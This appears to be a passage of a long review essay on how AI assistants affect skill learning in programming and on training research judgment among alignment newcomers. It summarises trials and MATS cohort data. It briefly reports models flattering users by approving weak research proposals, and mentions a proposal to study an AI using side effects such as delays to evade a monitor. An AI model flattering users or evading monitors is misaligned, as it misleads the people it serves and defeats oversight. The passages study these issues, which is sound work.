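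More than half of these participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the people without AI did better on average at every level of experience. Experienced programmers can evidently also learn less about a new tool when they use AI.

A smaller pilot with 20 people found a larger loss (d = 1.7) and a clear time saving. Many people without AI had lost time to basic Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main trial. AI therefore saved some of the time in the pilot by removing obstacles unrelated to the skill being learned, which is help a newcomer should accept. The larger loss is harder to interpret because small pilots often exaggerate effects.

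### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns.

| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
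| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. The table can't show whether asking questions or delegating caused this difference, because people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who found Trio confusing may have been more likely to paste in one error message after another, and would perhaps have done badly on the quiz anyway. The groups are also small, with between two and seven people in each row, and the 86% at the top is the average of two people.

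The randomized trials of tutoring habits are better evidence that the way people use AI matters. If it also matters in coding, the remedy takes little extra time, since people who had the AI write their code and then asked about it took only four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything.

Retyping the AI's code seems to be a poor compromise, because people who retyped it took longer than those who pasted it and scored no better on the quiz.

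### How much faster the work has to be

The formula for training time gives a rough idea of how much this loss matters. If quiz scores measure learning, people with AI learned 50/67 as much as people without it, so the learning factor λ is about 0.75. If researchers must still learn as much to become independent, AI has to make the work 67/50, or 1.34, times faster for training to take no longer than before. In this trial it made the work only about 1.09 times faster, which would turn four years of training into almost five.

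Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found nearly the same λ with a much larger time saving. They gave 55 computer science students three introductory programming tasks in C. Students with ChatGPT wrote better code than students with an ordinary search engine (89% of available points compared with 69%) and took 16.4 minutes instead of 24.1. But they remembered less about the tasks and their own solutions, scoring 41% on a recall quiz straight afterwards, compared with 53% for the search group, and 39% compared with 52% two days later. The later scores give a λ of 0.75, but s is 1.47, so four years of training would shrink to about 3.6.

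The two trials found similar losses in learning per task but imply opposite effects on training time. With the speed factor of 1.7 from the 26-week project, a λ of 0.75 would shorten four years of training to about 3.1. Even the four people who had the AI write everything scored 58% as much as those who coded by hand, almost exactly the break-even point for the 26-week project.

This is weak reassurance, because s and λ come from different settings. A newcomer whose project goes 1.7 times faster has probably handed more of the work to AI than Shen and Tamkin's participants did, and may learn less from it. The project may also not go that much faster. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* found a large productivity gain in laboratory studies (0.73), but much smaller gains in companies (0.19) and open-source projects (0.01), neither distinguishable from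 zero. Those studies ended in 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

A quiz score is also a crude measure of λ, because it includes what people knew before they started. Of Shen and Tamkin's participants, 38 had already used a similar library, and nobody took a test on Trio beforehand. If they could have answered 20% of the questions before the tasks, people with AI gained 30 points and people without it gained 47, so λ is 0.64 and the break-even speed rises to 1.57. Bergh and Vassar's result is even more sensitive to prior knowledge. If their students could have answered more than about 11% of the questions before starting, which seems likely since some covered general programming concepts, AI no longer shortens training.

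The quizzes may also exaggerate the loss because some of what people forgot is seldom needed in research. For one of Bergh and Vassar's questions, students had to recall a line of their own code. Right after the session, 85% of the search group could do so accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. λ is also supposed to cover a whole project cycle, including choosing the question and judging the result, whereas these tasks came with the question already chosen and a definite right answer.

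### Understanding one's own code

Both of those trials used chat assistants. A coding agent changes the files directly, so the user doesn't even have to copy the code across. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a chatbot that could offer only short, generic snippets and refused to do the task. Chatbot users had to write the code themselves or adapt the snippets. Everyone had some AI help, so the trial tests how much it matters who writes the code.

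The 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a web version of noughts and crosses in which each player places two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board. Those with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code without access to it.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
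|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Overall, agent users got about 67% right and chatbot users about 84%. The gap was largest for recognising lines of code, but this is the least worrying difference, since people naturally recognise lines they have typed. It matters more that agent users often didn't know what an important piece of their program was for. But they were just as good as chatbot users at predicting what a change would do, which is arguably the closest of the four question types to debugging an experiment. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code.

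Next, the students had 20 minutes to extend their game by adding a new way to win, colouring the symbols and adding a reset button. This time everyone had only the chatbot. Students who had used the agent did about 4 percentage points better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Balepur and colleagues found two effects that nearly cancelled out. Agent users started from better code, which raised their extension score by about 18 points, but they understood it less well, which lowered the score by about 20. When the analysis controls for accuracy on the first task, agent users' small advantage becomes a disadvantage. Without the better starting code, they would have been about 14 points behind.

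That reversal may make the agent look worse than it is, because comparing students with equal first-task scores compares ordinary agent users with unusually good chatbot users. A chatbot user who completed the first task accurately was probably a strong programmer, whereas almost anyone could do it with the agent. For a similar reason, Bergh and Vassar decided not to adjust their results for time spent on the task, which the AI itself affected.

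Newcomers to alignment research usually extend a program more than once. Someone testing whether a warning lowers a model's maths score might change the same script every week for months. Good code from an agent helps at the start, but a newcomer who doesn't understand it will find it harder to change each time they do so themselves. If the agent makes the changes too, the newcomer's lack of understanding may not cause trouble until the agent misses a problem.

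The trial also shows how AI can hide a lack of skill from a mentor, as it did from the supervisor in Karamanis's story of Alice and Bob. Among chatbot users, those who knew more about web programming beforehand wrote more accurate code. Among agent users, prior knowledge made no detectable difference to accuracy, but it still strongly predicted how well they understood the result.

Agent users' scores also varied with how they worked, though they chose their own methods. Those who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time got 78% of the questions right, while those who accepted them automatically by typing their next request got 62%. The file-by-file group also knew more to begin with, and even they understood less than the average chatbot user. Six students asked the agent to explain the code and got only 64%, whereas the people who asked questions in Shen and Tamkin's study scored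 high. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that asking for an explanation reliably improves understanding.

Most people who used the agent knew they understood less but still preferred the agent. One student wondered why anyone should learn all this when an AI can build it.

### Giving up sooner

AI might also make people less willing to struggle with a problem, which would be serious for researchers because most experiments fail at first. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomized trials with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants solved a series of problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar that already had the answers. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. Participants could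 skip any problem.

In the first trial, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for people who hadn't. But Liu and colleagues had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The AI group may therefore have kept more people who were bad at fractions. Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second trial by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap was smaller, at 71% compared with 77% (d = −0.20). People who had used AI also skipped slightly more problems, 10% compared with 7%, though this could be chance. The gaps were larger in a third trial, on reading comprehension, where people who had used AI solved 76% of the problems compared with 89%, and skipped 8% compared with 1%.

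The loss was concentrated among the 61% of the AI group in the second trial who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the test at the start, which makes it less likely that those who sought answers were worse at fractions, though they may still have cared less about the task.

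The participants probably missed some practice and lost patience, since ten minutes with a chatbot can't have made adults forget how to add fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that once an AI has solved problems in seconds, doing them by hand feels like more effort. People who never work alone may also fail to find out what they are capable of. Participants received under four dollars whether or not their answers were right, so they had little reason to persist. A fellow who has moved cities to work on a project has much stronger reasons to persist, and might carry on despite being annoyed to lose the agent. The trials show that motivation can change briefly, but not whether the change builds up over months.

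### Trials that found no loss, or a gain

Not every trial finds harm. A randomized trial at the University of Minnesota let one group of second- and third-year law students use AI from the start and another use it only for final editing, with about 100 students in total. Those who used AI early did better later, even after they lost access to it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors who ran the trial, credits a stronger understanding of the governing law, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Midwest Frontier AI objects that the trial didn't strictly compare AI with no AI. This objection matters less for the unassisted work in the middle of the trial, because the comparison group apparently hadn't used AI by then.

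The law students' result probably differs from the programmers' because of what the AI produced. It helped the students understand a set of legal materials, and they then had to apply the same law themselves. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study could get working code without reading it. A newcomer who has an AI organise ten papers on deception and then designs an experiment from the result is in the law students' position, while one who has it write the experiment's code is closer to the programmers'.

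How much people learn from an AI's work may also depend on their experience. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The design, registered as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, had both groups write sections of patents and criticise existing drafts, with independent raters judging the quality. Senior lawyers can presumably see what is good about an AI's draft and borrow it. If research works the same way, newcomers would learn more from an agent's work after doing some of that kind of work by hand.

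In Contractor and Reyes's own trial, undergraduates with AI learned more on average, but those who had it do the work may not have. Contractor and Reyes read the students' chat logs and found that 9% of those who used AI had it do the work, 61% worked alongside it, and most of the rest did both. The essays of those who had it do the work scored 1.5 standard deviations above essays written without AI. When the same students wrote without AI a week later, they scored slightly below the comparison group, while those who had worked alongside the AI still scored above it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the students chose their own approach and only a handful delegated everything.

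Other results fall in between. Bergh and Vassar describe an earlier trial in which AI improved beginners' Python coding but made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used a game where players try to hold as many discs as possible, and found that having had AI help made no reliable difference to how people played without it. Players who often reasoned aloud to the AI did better unassisted than people who had never had help (d = 0.59). *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) used logic puzzles and varied how much it cost to ask for help. People asked more when it cost less, and those who asked did worse afterwards. Those who put in more effort of their own improved more.

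In the meta-analysis of programming studies, the average effect was −0.06 on exams where students couldn't use AI, with a confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.24, and 0.76 on exams where they could. The near-zero average on exams without AI is compatible with some people learning more and others less, as the individual trials suggest.

These studies more consistently show that people's work with AI is a poor guide to what they can do without it. In the disc game, people who did better with AI tended to do worse afterwards (a correlation of −0.31). Wu and colleagues found that predictions based on assisted scores overestimated what people could do alone. To find out whether a fellow understands an experiment, a mentor will have to ask the fellow to explain it without the agent's help.

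### Older models and longer training

None of the sessions described here lasted much more than two hours, and the longest follow-up was about a week. Research training takes years, and over that time the effect could change in either direction. People might learn to use agents well after a few bad experiences, or small losses might add up. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites one study that ran for weeks. In that study, people's accuracy before they got help didn't detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items straight after using AI declined. The paper also says that the existing trials don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

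Records of practice cover longer periods but are harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Yao inferred AI use from signs such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries after an error, but someone who solves more problems at the first attempt may have become a better programmer. The results are consistent with the idea that contests that ban AI admit people who use it alongside their own practice and exclude people who use it as a replacement.

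The studies also used old models: GPT-4o in Shen and Tamkin, and GPT-4.1 in Balepur and colleagues. A current agent could probably finish both Trio tasks in a minute or two, with no errors for the participant to learn from. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss for this reason. But agents would also save more time, and learners could spend part of it understanding the code. Suppose an agent took two minutes, and a participant then questioned it for 13 minutes and scored 60% on the quiz. Then s would be 1.67 and λ would be 0.9, well past the break-even point. People might not spend the 13 minutes that way, though, especially with a deadline coming.

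Better agents also strengthen the objection that the lost skills no longer matter. If an agent will always be available to write code with Trio, a researcher has little reason to remember how Trio works. On this view, the test should let everyone use an agent instead of making them work unassisted.

The usual reply is that people need these skills to check what agents produce. For this reason, Shen and Tamkin tested debugging, code reading and concepts, which a person needs to notice errors in AI-written code, and left out writing code, which AI can do. The largest loss was in debugging. The meta-analysis calls it a paradox that AI makes critical evaluation more important in professional work while giving students less practice at it.

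This is a good reply, especially for research, where an error like the cut-off answers can easily go unnoticed. But none of these trials tested whether people who had learned with AI were worse at catching an agent's mistakes. Knowing Trio's rules may matter less for that than knowing which checks to run. A better test would give both groups an agent, plant an error in an experiment the agent had written, and see who found it.

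The trials also cover only the skills with the fastest feedback. If λ is 0.75 for debugging alone, researchers needn't become independent any later, because choosing problems takes longer to learn than debugging. If λ is also 0.75 for choosing problems, the eight three-month cycles in the earlier example become almost eleven, and the training takes 32 months instead of 24. We can't tell from the trials which case is closer to the truth, because nobody in them had to choose a problem.

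## Whether research judgment can be learned faster

Newcomers are slow to learn which problems to choose because they seldom find out whether they chose well. Nanda argued in May 2025 that people mostly learn research taste rather than being born with it. He compares researchers to neural networks in training, where each decision whose outcome they eventually see is an example to learn from. They can therefore learn faster by getting more examples or by learning more from each one.

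A newcomer's own projects supply perhaps two examples a year. A mentor can supply ten in an hour by saying which of ten ideas sound hopeless, though these verdicts are opinions rather than results. In Nanda's method for learning the most from them, the newcomer predicts the mentor's answer and the reason for it before asking whether to run experiment A or B. If the prediction is wrong, they find out what the mentor knew or noticed that they didn't. They then restate the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask what they missed. A fellow whose model's maths score fell from 74% to 51% might expect the mentor to be excited. If the mentor instead asks how many answers were blank, the fellow learns a check they hadn't thought of.

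*Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021) suggests ways for researchers to get much more feedback, though of lower quality. Chris Olah, who helped found mechanistic interpretability, suggests that researchers write a list of ideas, have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ones they still disagree about. Another exercise is to watch for other people publishing ideas they once had, and compare the results with what they expected. Someone who brainstorms seriously has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, so other people end up testing many of them. Olah thinks the exercises have helped him and the occasional person he mentored, which is about as much evidence as Nanda has for his method.

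AI could supply more examples by running more experiments, by turning old papers into exercises, or by rating ideas when no mentor is available.

### More experiments

Agents can now run small experiments cheaply. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six recent models seven new papers on language processing and had them propose experiments in sets of five. The models set a pass mark for each experiment, estimated the probability of reaching it, and ranked the five. Other agents then attempted all 415 proposed experiments. The median experiment took 12 minutes to implement, and a set of five cost about $15 when a single agent proposed it.

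A newcomer could make the forecasts themselves and let an agent do the rest. They could track their accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passes, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the result passes and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The models in Kanke's study averaged 0.19.

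Researchers see how the ideas they pursued turned out, but they almost never find out how the ones they rejected would have done. When experiments cost about $3 each, a newcomer can test the rejected ideas too and learn whether they ranked the ideas well.

This mostly trains judgment about small decisions. Each experiment in the study had at most 45 minutes on one machine, and passing didn't always mean the result was informative. Three models reviewed the experiments and found the evidence inconclusive in a fifth of the sound ones that passed, and informative in half of the sound ones that failed. A newcomer who only counted passes would therefore learn to propose experiments that are likely to pass.

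They also couldn't yet leave the choice of experiment to the agent. The agents' top-ranked experiment was the one the reviewing models valued most in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment an agent wrote first was the reviewing models' favorite about as often. Kanke had no human judges, and a person with good research taste might have scored the experiments differently.

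### Past papers with the results hidden

Published papers contain thousands of outcomes that a newcomer can try to predict. Nanda recommends guessing a paper's methods, results and limitations before reading them. An AI tutor could run this exercise by describing two competing methods, asking which worked better and why, and then revealing the answer.

Researchers have already collected suitable practice material, though they meant it for models. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, including 1,585 that people checked and 6,000 for training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) takes similar pairs from public leaderboards. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) would suit practice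 at spotting bad designs, because it removes the results from 1,099 conference submissions and keeps the reviewers' scores for soundness.

Some evidence suggests that examples like these can teach judgment, at least to a model. GPT-4.1 picked the better idea in a pair about half the time until Wen and colleagues trained it on the 6,000 pairs, after which it was right 77% of the time. The same training raised an older model's accuracy only from 45% to 54%, perhaps because that model knew less about recent research. People might also need to know a field fairly well before such practice helps. At 20 pairs a week, a person would take almost six years to see 6,000, but people can often learn from far fewer examples than a model needs.

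Experts find the task hard too. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, who spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of five experts was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%.

Papers are also a biased sample, because failed ideas often go unpublished. A paper's own method tends to beat the alternatives, so a learner might just learn to pick whichever method sounds newer. A newcomer who wants to compare their predictions with a model's needs to check that the model doesn't already know the paper. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* suggests giving the model only the title and authors and seeing how much it recalls.

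### AI verdicts in place of a mentor's

A newcomer can't use either of these methods to find out whether their own idea deserves six months of work. People usually ask a mentor, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether a model would give a similar answer.

The team started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45 in total. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of mostly automated selection, which favoured proposals resembling the human ones, left three per question, or 135 in all. One proposal is to study whether an AI working under a monitoring system could use side effects such as delays to work out how to evade it.

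Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. This took about ten minutes per proposal in total.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. In 23% of disagreements, they had different expectations about what would work. In 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17%, some had misread a proposal. Discussion helped only when researchers were strongly confident in their judgments. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs where a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart.

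| Who is choosing | Agreement with a researcher's preference |
|---|---|
| Another researcher, before any discussion | 53% |
| Another researcher, after discussion, where the first was strongly confident | 68% |
| Other researchers, on the final 92 pairs | 77% |
| Best of 19 models (Claude Fable 5), on the final 92 pairs | 60% |
| Worst model (Gemini 3.1 Pro), on the final 92 pairs | 41% |
| Someone guessing | 50% |

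Each model's score was uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best was barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned longer, and companies have released stronger models since.

Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only 31% of pairs whose proposals answered the same question. A fellow who asks a model which of three approaches to their problem is best is asking it to compare proposals of the second kind. The models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question, although their instructions said not to. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. There were only 18 such pairs, but a fellow can easily leave the question out and see whether the answer changes.

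### Agreeing with experts and being right

If a model reached 77%, a newcomer could reasonably use its choices instead of those of an experienced researcher who had spent ten minutes on each proposal and discussed it with a colleague. This is a higher standard than one mentor's quick opinion. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had been able to discuss their judgments. A reply on behalf of *TASTE* accepted that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

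The score also covers only the easier choices, where a confident researcher saw a large difference. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so a model could score fairly well by imitating that person's taste.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can pick research that succeeds, because nobody carried out the proposals. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out an idea written by either an expert or a model. Reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing who had the idea. Their scores mostly correlated only weakly with the scores other reviewers had given the ideas beforehand. Reviewers first rated the models' ideas as more exciting than the experts', but the models' excitement scores fell by almost two points out of ten after the projects were carried out, while the experts' barely changed.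 All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so expert opinion may predict success better or worse in other areas.

Experts may also agree because they make the same mistakes. The experts that Wen and colleagues recruited agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, although the majority was right only about half the time. This is only weak evidence of shared errors, because five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time. The experts also often chose the more mathematically complex idea when it was the one that didn't work, which is better evidence. A model that learned to predict these experts perfectly would overrate complexity too.

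### Flattery and borrowed preferences

Models are also too quick to approve ideas. Ho and colleagues asked 12 models to judge proposals from the submissions they had collected, and on average the models approved 74% of those that reviewers had found weak in design. The reviewers had seen the full papers, which could make the comparison unfair, but the figure was still 65% on a smaller set that experts had judged from the proposals alone. Nobody told the models that the person asking had written the proposal, so flattery could make them approve even more weak proposals when a newcomer asks about their own.

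Asking for harsher criticism doesn't solve the problem. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, the models approved only 20% of the weak proposals, but they also recognised only 36% of the good ones, down from 92%. GPT-5.4 rejected every good proposal. Nanda's trick of asking for brutal honesty might therefore produce criticism that is as uninformative as the praise it replaces.

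Asking a model which of two ideas is better should be more reliable than asking it to rate one idea, since a model that rates every idea highly still has to pick one. A newcomer should ask twice, reversing the order the second time, because Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order alone changed one model's stated probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points.

Some biases are unrelated to pleasing the user. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 40 questions from newly accepted papers. The model correctly classified 98% of them as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. A newcomer with an original idea could easily conclude that somebody had already partly done it.

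Errors like these matter more if thousands of newcomers rely on the same few models. Mentors are also biased, but in different ways, so their students end up disagreeing. In one of Kanke's tests, the four larger models each proposed experiments twice, and all eight sets began with the same check of the same argument. When models ranked experiments, they tended to rank obvious next steps highly, and the rankings were more similar among models from the same company. Newcomers who followed these rankings would probably choose the same obvious projects.

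Switching models changes the biases but doesn't necessarily remove them. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two models score 73,489 health and life sciences articles. The models favoured different topics, so at least one must have been biased. Both were smaller, openly available models, and nobody seems to have done the same for alignment papers.

Models might pass on weak ideas as well as narrow ones. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers in the same areas later published. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the papers but rarely took the same specific approaches. Experts who reviewed a sample blind gave the lowest marks to the AI proposals that no human paper resembled. The review was needed because researchers don't always choose well, so a proposal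 unlike any of their papers could still have been better.

Following human experts carries a similar risk. Olah advises researchers to ask where their community's taste has been wrong in recent years, and to work out the strongest case for a neighbouring group's view. He also quotes Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, who thinks most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected. Olah sees a lot of truth in this, but warns that we mainly hear it from people who ignored their mentors and succeeded.

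### Twenty ratings a week

Many unreliable verdicts can be worth more than a few reliable ones, but only if their errors are random. Suppose a newcomer often has to choose between a simple study and an elaborate one, and the simple one is better 70% of the time. They will learn this if most of the verdicts they get favour the simple study.

A researcher who completes one project every six months gets eight results in four years. Even on the generous assumption that each project also reveals how the alternative would have turned out, there is only an 81% chance that most of the eight results favour the simple study.

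Now suppose they get 20 ratings a week, each comparing a simple study with an elaborate one. If the ratings are always accurate, about 14 of the 20 will favour the simple study, and the chance that most do is 95%. They would therefore learn this lesson more reliably from one week of accurate ratings than from four years of projects.

If each rating is right only 60% of the time, with random errors, it favours the simple study 54% of the time. This happens when the simple study is better and the rating is right (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42), or when it is worse and the rating is wrong (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12). After a week, the newcomer has learned almost nothing. But random errors gradually cancel out, and after 22 weeks the chance that most ratings favour the simple study is about 95%.

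A different rater might also be right 60% of the time, but make all its mistakes by favouring elaborate studies. The simple study is better in 70% of cases, but this rater favours it in only 30%. It favours the elaborate study in the other 70%, rightly in 30% of cases and wrongly in 40%. The newcomer therefore learns that elaborate studies are usually better, and more ratings only make them more certain of this mistake.

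| Source of the ratings | Share favouring the simple study | Chance that most do after 1 week | Chance after 22 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accurate | 70% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| Right 60% of the time, random errors | 54% | 56% | 95% |
| Right 60% of the time, always errs towards elaborate studies | 30% | 2% | Nearly 0% |

The average of n ratings has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n, where b is the rater's consistent bias and σ² is the variance of the random error in one rating. Collecting more ratings shrinks σ²/n but leaves b² unchanged.

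A newcomer can't tell from an accuracy figure like the one for Fable 5 whether a rater that is right 60% of the time is biased or makes random mistakes, but a good mentor could help them find out. If the mentor judged 20 of the same pairs correctly, they would disagree with either rater about eight times. The mentor would prefer the simple study in all eight disagreements with the biased rater, but in only five or six with the random one. A newcomer could therefore get most of their ratings from a model and use scarce mentor time to look for patterns in its mistakes. A second model would also help, as long as it didn't have the same bias.

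Real taste is harder to learn than this, because it isn't a single rule and few newcomers can think of 20 good pairs of ideas every week. But the possible gain is large enough to justify a trial. If this kind of practice taught a newcomer as much as two of their eight six-month projects, training would take three years instead of four. Nobody seems to have run a trial in which newcomers practise on ratings or hidden results and then choose their own problems.

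### Finding out whether a direction mattered

Newcomers will probably still have to wait years to learn whether a research direction mattered. For example, a fellow who develops a test for whether models hide their abilities might find out within weeks, with an agent's help, whether it works on current models. But the test's value depends on whether later models hide abilities in a way it can catch, whether developers use it, and whether another method makes it unnecessary, and faster coding doesn't make any of that happen sooner.

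AI verdicts may also be least useful for judging a proposal's importance. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair would matter more for safety if it succeeded. The answers correlated much more strongly with the models' own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) than with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). This doesn't prove that the models were wrong about importance, because the researchers may have cared more about other qualities, such as novelty. Nobody can check yet whether the models were right, because much of this research depends on forecasts about AI systems that don't exist.

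A newcomer can see within a year whether other people cite their work or build on it, but this doesn't guarantee that the direction is good, because a whole field can spend years on one that leads nowhere. Olah suggests reading the history of science and asking why some researchers pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. This works best in old fields, where people know how things turned out. Alignment was a tiny field until recently, so it has few directions whose outcomes are known.

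## What has been observed among researchers in training

Nobody can yet know what kind of researchers today's newcomers will become, so claims that AI is already changing their training rest mostly on what mentors and fellows have noticed within a few months. Unlike most of the trials, these observations concern people learning to do research, but they are much easier to misinterpret than trial results.

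### Better fellows or better tools

Neel Nanda wrote in September 2025 that his MATS fellows of six months earlier had been strikingly better than those of a year earlier. He credited a good part of the improvement to much better language models.

Nanda compared two groups, from roughly autumn 2024 and spring 2025, rather than tracking the same people over time. Coding agents weren't yet widely used, so his remark is mainly about chat assistants and AI features in code editors. He gave no measurements, and any mentor who takes a few fellows at a time will sometimes get an unusually good group by chance.

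The people admitted later may also have been stronger. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025. Mentors had more people to choose from, but many of the extra applicants may have been weak, so this doesn't prove that the people admitted got better. Nanda also had more mentoring experience by the time the later group arrived.

Another possibility is that he mistook better work for greater skill. Nanda's notice to applicants, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, lets them use AI for coding, writing or anything else, because he wants to know how well they will do with the tools they would really use. This is a sensible way to choose a collaborator, but it makes someone with a better model look like a better researcher.

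MATS has seen that AI can hide differences in skill. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (MATS, 2026) covers 393 applicants who took a test of research taste, in which they evaluated a made-up research direction. MATS flagged 24 of them for misusing AI. They averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the 64.4 averaged by the 55 people in the top tier. Only three of the 24 appeared on any mentor's list, so mentors apparently relied on more than the scores. But anyone who misused AI without being caught could have looked like one of the best applicants.

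If better models had improved fellows everywhere, other mentors would probably have noticed too. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) compares mentors' ratings across four cohorts.

| Cohort | Approximate start | Average rating out of 10 | Fellows rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Mid-2024 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7 | Early 2025 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8 | Mid-2025 | 7.16 | 25% |
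| 9 | Early 2026 | 7.52 | 40% |

Cohorts 6 and 7 are the closest to the groups Nanda compared, and the difference between their average ratings is small enough to be chance. MATS calls the ratings remarkably stable throughout, which seems to understate the change in cohort 9, where the share of highly rated fellows was nearly twice that of cohort 6. Better tools are one possible explanation, but MATS also added some central review of applications for cohort 9. The ratings could also hide an improvement if mentors expect more from fellows with better tools.

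Mentors' scores are a poor measure of judgment in particular. Mentors score fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* (2026) finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores. A fellow whose agent produces results quickly may therefore get higher scores for everything else.

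Nanda's remark is fairly good evidence that fellows with better models do better work, which supports a higher speed factor, s, in the formula for training time. It provides hardly any evidence about the learning factor, λ, because nobody tested what the fellows could do without the models.

### What fellows gained, and from whom

Fellows tend to credit both skills and contacts. MATS (2026) reports a survey of 123 former fellows in the third quarter of 2025. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 named greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concludes that connections and credentials matter most. Skill was the most common single answer, but the other three together were named more than twice as often. Successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond, and the published results don't mention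 AI.

The survey in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* could serve as a baseline because it predates coding agents. Fellows judged that they had improved by 1.93 points out of 10 in breadth of knowledge, 1.53 in depth of technical skill and 1.35 in research taste, and 38% considered mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. If AI now frees fellows to practise judgment, the gain in taste should have grown relative to the gain in technical skill. MATS could easily check this by asking the same questions again. But these are fellows' own estimates, and students in the tutoring trials were often wrong about how much AI had taught them.

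A fellow from cohort 9 (January to March 2026) reported usually having two copies of Claude running separate experiments, with one or two more on small jobs such as plotting. When the fellow tried to run four real experiments at once, all four had critical logical flaws, because the fellow couldn't keep track of them well enough to supervise Claude. Agents made it possible to run more experiments, but only as many as one person could keep track of.

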